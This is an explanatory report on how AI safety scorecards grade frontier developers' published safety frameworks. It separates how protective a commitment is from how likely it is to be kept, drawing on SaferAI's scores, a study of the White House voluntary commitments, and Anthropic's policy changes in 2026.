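# Scoring AI safety commitments by how protective they are and how likely they are to be kept

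## What is being scored when a safety commitment gets a grade?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish policies on what they will do if those models become dangerous. Several research and advocacy groups grade these policies, but they do not all measure the same thing. One may grade a promise on how much harm it would prevent and another on how likely the company is to keep it, so a company can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

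### Frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual parts. The developer works out how its models could lead to catastrophe, typically through help with biological or chemical weapons, through cyberattacks, or through humans losing control of the system. It also explains how it will test for the relevant abilities, which safeguards it will apply at each level of ability, and who inside the company makes sure that all this happens. Alaga and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which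 they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

A commitment is a specific statement, in a framework or in a pledge to a government, of what the developer will do. Some commitments apply all the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The commitments that people argue about most are conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X (the trigger), then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will hold back the model's release or even its development until they are. Part of the appeal is political, since people who expect dangerous AI next year and people who never expect it can both accept a promise that requires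 safeguards only if the capability appears.

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a good example from OpenAI's framework. The trigger is a model that gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI labels this level "High". In response, OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and to have appropriate security controls in place during development. Another trigger, "Critical", covers among other things a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

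Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave much to judgement, usually the developer's own. One trigger in Anthropic's policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, where the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the cause. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company had placed its newest model below the threshold in documentation dated the day before, while conceding that the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true. But five days before the filing, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that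 the catastrophic risks from those models were low. To judge whether a developer kept an if-then promise, a grader must first decide whether the condition had been met.

It can also be unclear which sentences are promises. For the same trigger, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic checks on how its models behave. The next column lists stronger measures it thinks the whole industry needs, including security that could probably stop well-resourced states from stealing a model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these measures "unilaterally", but a careless grader could give it credit for both columns.

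### The Seoul commitments and who published

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments turned this practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the big American developers alongside Zhipu from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and others.

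AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces a voluntary text in which each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework was to name thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published the changes and gave reasons. That clause matters to anyone who wants to penalise companies for rewriting their promises.

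More organisations signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions on 7 February 2025, and METR counts four, for a total of 20 signatories. Only four companies had a framework when Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric in 2024. By December 2025 twelve did: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology,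 still found no published framework at Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, and still urged Mistral to publish a full one.

Frameworks have since gained some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but adds that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

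### Promise, forecast and record

A grader can score three different things: how much protection a safety commitment promises, what the developer will actually do when the time comes, and what the developer has already done. The second is a forecast, and it depends on matters outside the document, such as money, rivals, staffing, the law, and the character of the people in charge.

The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is easy to check because it had a deadline. Most if-then commitments have no deadline and can't be tested until their condition is met. A company that has never built a model able to help a novice make a weapon has neither kept nor broken its promise about such models. Its record on other promises may be the best evidence of whether it would keep this one, but those promises were smaller and easier to keep.

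Text and conduct can also move in opposite directions. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause the development and release of models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report the company's main argument, which is that a developer that stops alone falls behind and leaves less careful rivals to set the pace. In November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was a narrower step than the old policy required. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and describes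 the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. A grader who read only the policies would have marked Anthropic down in February and missed the pause in November, which was the bigger change in its conduct.

### How a strong promise and a modest one swap places

Suppose two developers are each close to building a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. One promises to stop all training as soon as a model shows that ability, and to resume only when outside experts agree that it is safe. This developer is raising money based on its next model, its rivals have promised nothing similar, and it has not hired anyone to test for the ability. The other developer promises only to keep its existing filters on dangerous biology questions and to keep paying the team that maintains them.

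The first developer ranks much higher if the score measures how protective the written promises are, while the second ranks much higher if it measures how likely each developer is to keep its word. Neither ranking is enough to determine which developer leaves the public safer. That depends on how likely the first developer is to break its promise and what it does if that happens. It might continue training with filters as good as its rival's, or with none.

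Stringency (S) is how much protection a commitment would give if the developer kept it in full, scored from 0 to 100 in the worked examples. Probability of fulfilment (p) is the chance that the developer does what it promised, given that the trigger has occurred. It is conditional on the trigger because the possibility that a developer's models never reach it doesn't make the developer more or less trustworthy. Fallback (F) is the protection that remains if the developer breaks the commitment, scored on the same scale as S.

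The scoring terms are clearer than the commitments they are applied to. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, commits the company to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. This promise is likely to be kept because almost anything Amazon did could count as keeping it, which should worry a grader. Stelling and colleagues complain that such vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

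A strong promise can have value even if the developer will probably break it. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company would not follow. Yet they think losing the pause commitment did real harm, because the commitment had made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards. On that view, the written promise helped constrain the company's conduct, so a grader cannot treat how strict a commitment is and how likely it is to be kept as wholly separate.

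### The designs and the scorecards

Graders handle a commitment's stringency and its probability of being kept in three main ways. In expected-value scoring, the grader averages the protection the public gets if the developer keeps the commitment and the protection it gets if the developer does not, weighting each by its probability. With two separate scores, the grader reports stringency and probability and lets the reader weigh them. With a revision penalty, the grader deducts points when a developer weakens a commitment or changes it without stating a reason.

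Existing scorecards fall at different points along this range. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI grade the written text of twelve frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on both documents and conduct, and its risk assessment section counts only assessments that companies have carried out. AI Lab Watch, a website that Stelling and colleagues list among earlier scored assessments, rates companies on their safety practices. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI covers both whether a framework would work and whether the company will follow it, but they propose the grades without giving any to real companies. A separate study grades how well AI companies' public conduct matched the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

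"Credibility" has two meanings in this literature. Alaga and colleagues use it for how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable "if adhered to", and they assess whether the developer will adhere to it under a separate heading, adherence. The Future of Life Institute uses it to mean that people can believe a company will keep its commitments, as when it advises Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing and "restore credibility of commitments". The developer that promised to stop all training has a highly credible policy in the first sense but hardly any credibility in the second. This report uses "stringency" for the protection a promise would give and "probability of fulfilment" for the chance that the developer keeps it, and uses "credibility" only in quotations.

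## How do scorecards grade how protective a written commitment is?

In a study by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues read more than 100 pages of safety frameworks from twelve developers and scored each developer on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they publish the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. SaferAI mostly gives points for describing risk management fully, and a full description can contain a weak promise, so a higher total does not necessarily mean a more protective set of promises.

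### What earns points

SaferAI's standard draws largely on older industries. In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues described how a developer should manage severe risks, combining established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with what AI developers had begun to do. Stelling and colleagues turned that description into criteria in four groups. Under risk identification, a developer earns points for listing the dangers it watches for, looking for dangers nobody has listed yet, and working out how each could lead to harm. Under risk analysis and evaluation, it has to state how much risk it will accept and choose measurable thresholds that keep risk within that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and the evidence that they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what outsiders are told. Each group counts for a quarter of the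 total, and within each group the researchers give more weight to practices they consider more important.

Each criterion comes with a checklist, and a grader gives it one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A developer that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%. A mark of 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to tell silence from a passing mention than to tell one middling answer from another. A grader undecided between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" has to choose either 25% or 50%.

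SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on research papers and developers' reports on individual models as well as frameworks. Stelling and colleagues grade only the frameworks, partly because a framework is a standing promise while a paper may describe something a developer did once, and partly because large companies publish far more than small ones. A developer therefore gets no credit for a practice that its framework doesn't commit it to. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how it let testers look freely for unexpected harms, but it scores 0% for seeking out unknown risks because its framework contains no such commitment.

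A developer that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will", because a framework is partly meant to settle a plan before the danger arrives, while regulators and the public can still examine it. On sharing information with governments and other companies, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each score 90% because they specify what they will share and with whom. Half of the developers score 25% or less, and the low scorers tend to write that they "may" or "aim to" share something. Independent checks can make up for gaps in a developer's own account. For example, a developer's mark for security measures can rest entirely on strong third-party verification if that earns a higher mark than the developer's own description and proof.

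The rule about wording does not always separate firm promises from loose ones. One criterion covers whether a developer will halt development when it cannot implement the required safeguards, and four developers share the top score of 50%. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" once a model reaches its critical level, though it does not address withdrawing a model that people already use. Meta also commits to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise could lapse if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI gets the same score as OpenAI for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to do nothing.

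### One criterion, from checklist to score

A risk tolerance is the most risk a developer is willing to accept. One of SaferAI's criteria requires a developer to define its tolerance for every type of risk clearly and explicitly, at least in words. The definition could give an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons, or it could be a written scenario.

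Meta gets 75%, the best mark of the twelve. For each type of risk, it lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI gets 50%. It sets a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind gets 10%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. It declines to set any criteria for acceptable risk from models that might act against their developers' intentions, because it says its thresholds there are still exploratory.

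This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total score (the product of the weights at each level, 33% × 80% × 35% × 25%). Meta's 75% adds about 1.7 points to its overall score, while Google DeepMind's 10% adds about 0.2. Two neighbouring criteria carry the same weight and require probabilities as well. For full marks on both, a developer would have to write something like "we accept less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage". The highest mark any of the twelve developers gets on either criterion is 10%.

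### What the twelve frameworks scored

The overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
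| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a developer matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51% (their abstract gives 54%), nearly three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best is 75% and the median 20%. Board risk committees and internal auditors have a long history in banking, nuclear power and aviation, so developers have examples to copy. In risk analysis the combined best is only 28%. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a risk tolerance for an AI model or measure whether the model stays within it, in which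 case a low score there would be weak evidence of a developer's unwillingness.

Developers leave some subjects almost entirely unaddressed. Every developer scores 0% or 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that it has not listed. The median score is 6% for measures against losing control of a model, which some researchers consider one of the most severe risks. The median for having a senior executive responsible for risk is 0%, and only Anthropic describes such a position in detail.

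A developer's score depends on the benchmark. SaferAI gives Anthropic 34% and Amazon 18%. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gave them 82% and 58% when it graded developers' published safety policies at an earlier date against a list of best practices. SaferAI's standard is deliberately aspirational, and Stelling and colleagues expect low scores from a field this young, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic promises a third of the protection the public needs. The ranking of developers is more informative than the percentages, though it is unreliable where the gaps are small.

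Comparing two sets of scores gives some evidence of how unreliable the grading is. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) lists scores for five developers on nearly the same risk identification criteria as SaferAI's paper, with largely the same weights. Meta comes first in the institute's list with 33%, and OpenAI has 27%. In SaferAI's paper, Meta has 23% and OpenAI 32%. Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so the differences for Meta and OpenAI probably come from the grading. On one criterion, explaining why it leaves certain risks out, OpenAI has 10% in the institute's list and 50% in the paper.

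Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable graders could disagree. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. They point out that anyone who doubts a score can look up the quotation and the reasoning behind it. This is an advantage over a bare letter grade, but it does not make a difference of two or three points meaningful.

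The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Even without generous grading, a company that drafts its framework with help from the people who wrote the checklist will probably cover more of the checklist. But a framework can gain points that way without becoming much more protective.

### Full descriptions of weak promises

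Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A developer can earn a high mark for defining thresholds even if it sets them so high that a dangerous model gets through, or for promising outside audits even if it picks auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

The checklist gives companies no credit for tolerating less harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is a hundred deaths or $1 billion. If both companies kept to their thresholds, xAI's would protect the public from many disasters that OpenAI's would allow. Yet both score 50% for defining a tolerance in words, and on the next criterion, which requires some numbers and a probability, OpenAI gets 10% and xAI 0%. xAI does lose marks for not setting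 a tolerance for loss of control, which is fair.

The researchers reply that they would need internal documents and data on whether safeguards work to assess quality. They also see value in an explicit tolerance, whatever its level, because outsiders can then notice when a developer loosens it. The reply is convincing for audits and safeguards, whose quality nobody can judge from a promise to have them. It is less convincing for thresholds, because anyone can see from the text that a limit of a hundred deaths is stricter than one of thousands, and a grader could give points for that.

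Another problem with adding up weighted criteria is that the commitment to pause counts for little. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause but, as Williams and Freund explain, kept the company's existing safeguards. It also added a roadmap of non-binding goals. In SaferAI's scheme, the criterion on halting development carries 20% × 65% × 25% of the total, or about 3.3%. If a grader cut Anthropic's 50% on that criterion to zero and changed nothing else, the company would lose 1.6 points out of 100.

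The weight given to a commitment to pause seems too low. The other commitments depend on it, because without it a developer that misses its own safeguards can carry on. Yet in a weighted sum, leaving it out lowers the score about as much as leaving out a good description of risk tolerance. To measure stringency, a grader might instead cap the marks for safeguards when the developer does not say what happens if they are missing.

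### When a developer does not do what it wrote

xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations. In July 2025 it released a model called Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish such results. Grok 4 had also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack abilities in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published that August, no longer contained them. SaferAI nevertheless gives xAI 75%, level with the best of the twelve, for its commitments to inform the public about risks. A scorecard confined to frameworks has no place to record the missing model card.

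Stelling and colleagues raise the Grok 4 case themselves, as one of two ways that taking text at face value can mislead. The other is that a developer may do more than it writes down, and so score below a rival that documents more and does less. They answer that they chose practices they believe developers should document in public. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal liability, but they regard that exposure as the accountability a framework exists to provide. They take a low score to mean that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management. Outsiders can also check the written promise without access to the company.

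This is a good defence against the complaint that SaferAI underrates careful developers that say little. For developers that promise a lot and do little, the researchers can only recommend independent audits and hope that fines like California's will push those developers closer to keeping their commitments. The Future of Life Institute also cautions in its July 2026 index that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what developers do.

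Readers can easily take a grade of a company's written commitments as a grade of its practices. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier edition of SaferAI's ratings, from July 2025, and concluded that AI companies were nowhere near having strong risk management practices. But SaferAI had examined the companies' frameworks. Its scale makes this mistake easier because it describes the top marks in terms of "implementation", which graders cannot observe from a policy document.

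On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier may feel less pressure to act on what they write, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish.

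A high mark can reflect work a company already has reason to do, or a promise it does not yet have to keep. Stelling and colleagues' paper has an example of each. Amazon has the highest mark for security measures, 74%, for nearly three pages on its security infrastructure, including its encryption standards. It runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it already has strong reasons to do this well. G42 scores 90% for its security targets, which include making it highly unlikely that even a state-sponsored group could steal a model. A company can easily promise this while it has no model dangerous enough to require it, even though it would be hard to achieve. Stelling and colleagues suggest that further work compare the strength of commitments with documented practice. Until someone does, a high mark is weaker evidence of future protection for a company far from having such a model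 than for one close to it.

### Why Meta ranks above Google DeepMind

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. But AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, as Stelling and colleagues report. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs AI Lab Watch, credits companies for what they do as well as what they promise, and Google DeepMind does far more safety research than Meta. Google DeepMind scored 56% for safety research and Meta scored 28%. For planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind scored 26% and Meta scored 0%.

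SaferAI doesn't count research output, so Meta ranks above Google DeepMind because of its written commitments. Meta commits to working out how its models could cause each catastrophe and publishes example scenarios, which earns it 41% for risk modelling against Google DeepMind's 13%. It also commits in more detail to watching for new risks after release. Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion, for instance by saying that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues quote that phrase to explain the company's lower rank. Oddly, the same wording earns Google DeepMind 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, the highest mark of the twelve, compared with Meta's 50%.

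Stelling and colleagues regard the two rankings as complementary because they measure different things. That is fair, but Meta's lead is also very small, at one point in the main results and two in the detailed scores. The difference between Meta's 75% and Google DeepMind's 10% for stating a risk tolerance in words is worth 1.5 points by itself. The Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety frameworks in July 2026, using its own criteria and newer documents, and gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

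## How can a scorecard put a number on the chance that a commitment is kept?

Grading a developer's written promises doesn't measure how likely the developer is to keep them. A grader can estimate that chance from two kinds of evidence. One is the developer's arrangements for keeping its promises, such as the staff, money and internal checks behind a framework. The other is its record on earlier promises. Researchers have worked on grading both, but these grades are not probabilities, and converting them into probabilities requires assumptions that a scorecard should state.

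### Grading the arrangements

In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, the heading "adherence" covers three criteria and nine indicators.

| Criterion | Indicator | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Difficulty | Do the science and technology needed to meet the commitments exist, and has anyone done it before? |
| | Competence | Does the company have people with the right knowledge, skills and experience? |
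| | Resources | Does it set aside enough time, money and talent? |
| Compliance | Ownership | Is it clear who must carry out the framework? |
| | Incentives | Do those people gain by complying, or lose by not complying? |
| | Monitoring | Does the company check that they comply, for instance through drills or whistleblowing channels? |
| | Oversight | Do specific people, ideally others, supervise the work? |
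| Empowerment | Access to resources | Can the staff get time, training, money and information without long delays? |
| | Autonomy | Does the company protect them from interference, for instance by the product team? |

Anthropic's current policy gives a grader a fair amount of evidence. A Responsible Scaling Officer must carry out the policy, so ownership is clear. Staff can report breaches anonymously and can choose to report to an executive who does not answer to that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Oversight looks weaker because the same officer implements the policy, oversees its implementation and, with the chief executive, gives final approval to the company's reports on the risks of its models. Alaga and colleagues would prefer one set of people to do the work and another to supervise it. About once a year a third party reviews whether the company followed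 its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy gives no figure for money or staff. One grader could reasonably give the policy a B and another a C.

Alaga and colleagues define a B-grade framework as one that mostly satisfies the criteria, has only minor areas for improvement and reflects an effort that appears to match the stakes. Nobody can tell from this definition how often companies with a B keep their commitments. To find out, somebody would have to grade many companies, wait for their commitments to come due, and count how many were kept. Until then, one reader can take a B to mean a 60% chance that a commitment is kept and another 90%. Alaga and colleagues admit that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring tiers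 apart, and that they weight all the criteria equally even though some probably matter more than others.

Equal weights are a particular problem here because a single failure can break a promise. Suppose a grader gives a company a 90% chance of being able to meet a commitment, its staff a 90% chance of then trying to, and its managers a 30% chance of letting them. The average of the three is 70%, but all three have to go right, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%.

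The compliance indicators are also mostly about whether staff will follow the rules even when they find them a chore. The failures that matter most would probably start higher up, with a chief executive and a board who decide that a promise is no longer worth keeping. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the company changed the policy itself, so no employee had to disobey anything. The autonomy indicator comes close to covering this kind of decision, but none of the nine covers what rivals are doing or how badly the company needs its next model to sell, so a grader has to add a guess about those.

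### The record on the White House commitments

Building a track record requires listing a company's promises and checking each one. AI Lab Watch lists companies' commitments on a page separate from its scorecard, and argues that companies should show that they are doing what they announced. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks one set of promises.

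Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks with governments and one another, mark images and audio made by AI, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

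Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, worded as in the original text, and scored every company yes or no on each. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The team settled the rest by discussion.

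The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, which is 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was doing anyway. The worst result was on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper puts the average at 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17%.)

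A zero in this study means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so the company may have broken the promise or kept it without publishing anything. Apart from reporting on their models, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and they have decent reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. The researchers found public evidence for 25 of OpenAI's 30 items, so OpenAI kept between 83% and 100% of them, depending on what it did about the other five. The same range is 13% to 100% for Apple, and 17% to 100% for weight security across all 16 companies. The scores are therefore closer to lower bounds than to estimates. Using 53% as the chance that an AI company keeps a voluntary promise assumes that every promise without sufficient public evidence was broken.

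Some of the points awarded are also doubtful, so the score is not a firm lower bound. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps toward a commitment even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Every company got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government consortium.

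The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-made images and audio. Half of the companies did not make models that produce either, and many of these received full points because they had nothing to mark. Removing the 32 points that went to those eight companies lowers the overall average only slightly, to about 50%, but the change can be large for an individual company. A company with no such models and 11 out of 30 points (37%) would drop to 7 out of 26 (27%).

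Read strictly, the July 2023 commitments cover only models more powerful than the best then available, and the September version covers only models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that released nothing stronger arguably had not yet had to keep them. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model anyway, which makes sense for comparing practices but is less helpful to a grader who wants to know what companies do once a commitment takes effect.

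The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is easier to score, because a company that doesn't publish one has broken the pledge. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list included 12 of the 20 signatories, a compliance rate of 60%. The rate is 70% if the grader accepts the substitutes that IBM and Samsung offered.

### From a record to a probability

The share of past promises a developer has kept is a poor estimate of the probability of fulfilment (p) when the record is short. A developer that kept three promises out of four would get 75%, but one that kept its only promise would get 100%, which is not credible. The usual remedy is to start from a prior, which is what the grader believed about p before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With k promises kept out of n, the average estimate of p is then (k + 1) /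 (n + 2). This is the same as starting the count with one extra promise kept and one extra broken.

For three out of four, that gives 4/6, or 0.67. The standard deviation, which measures how far the true value is likely to lie from the estimate, is the square root of m(1 − m) / (n + 3), where m is the estimate. Here it is about 0.18. A developer that kept 30 out of 40 also kept 75%, but its estimate is 31/42, or 0.74, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The chance that the developer's true rate is below one half is 19% for the shorter record and less than one in a thousand for the longer one.

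When the record is short, the result also depends heavily on the prior. A sceptic might start as if the developer had already kept one promise and broken three, and an admirer as if it had kept three and broken one. If the developer then keeps three of four commitments, the sceptic puts the chance that it keeps the next one at 0.50 and the admirer at 0.75. If it keeps 30 of 40, their estimates are 0.70 and 0.75. A grader could use the grades for arrangements to choose the prior, for example by giving a company with good staffing and oversight the admirer's. But with only a handful of tests, that choice largely determines the result, and nobody has yet shown that good grades justify the admirer's prior.

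The largest error in this calculation comes from counting untriggered promises as kept. Suppose a developer has made ten if-then commitments, and the conditions for two have come about. It kept one and broke the other. The company could truthfully advertise that 90% of its promises are unbroken, but it kept only 50% of those that were tested. Counting the eight untested promises as kept would raise the grader's estimate from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.10, making the developer look much more reliable and the estimate much more certain than the evidence supports.

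This mistake most benefits developers with the weakest models, because the conditions that trigger their commitments have rarely occurred. A company could also improve its number by adding promises about remote dangers. A scorecard can avoid both effects by reporting how many commitments came due alongside how many the developer kept, even when very few came due.

The formula assumes that all promises are equally hard to keep and that their outcomes are independent. But a change of chief executive or a shortage of money could lead a company to break several promises at once, so forty small promises from one company provide much less evidence than forty independent tests. Easier promises are also likely to come due first, so an estimate of 0.74 based on a record of publishing reports on time would be far too high for a promise to stop training a valuable model.

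### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic has announced that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which gives observers a chance to see what happens when an if-then commitment comes due. The company's policy sets two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, and Zinner reports that the company does not think its newest model is close to that. The second, which the company relied on in its November filing, is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

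The plan that takes effect at the threshold has five parts. Anthropic says it will complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, and systematically assess how its models behave. It also wants its own staff and tools to be better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes. The fifth part is to publish reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party. The policy sets no deadlines for the first four parts. The plan does not require Anthropic to hold back a model, so the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported at the end of November goes beyond it.

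An appendix does contain such a duty. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. A similar promise applies if all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments for their own safety. Anthropic says it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation has arisen, and will have to use its judgement. A grader would therefore also need to establish whether the condition about other companies was met before marking the promise as kept or broken.

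Even the duty to bring in outside reviewers is uncertain. Anthropic must complete a full external review whenever a risk report covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its November announcement on future models and does not count its newest model as crossing it. On a literal reading, then, no existing model is highly capable and the duty does not yet apply. But Anthropic also says it intends the definition to match the threshold, which suggests the opposite. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

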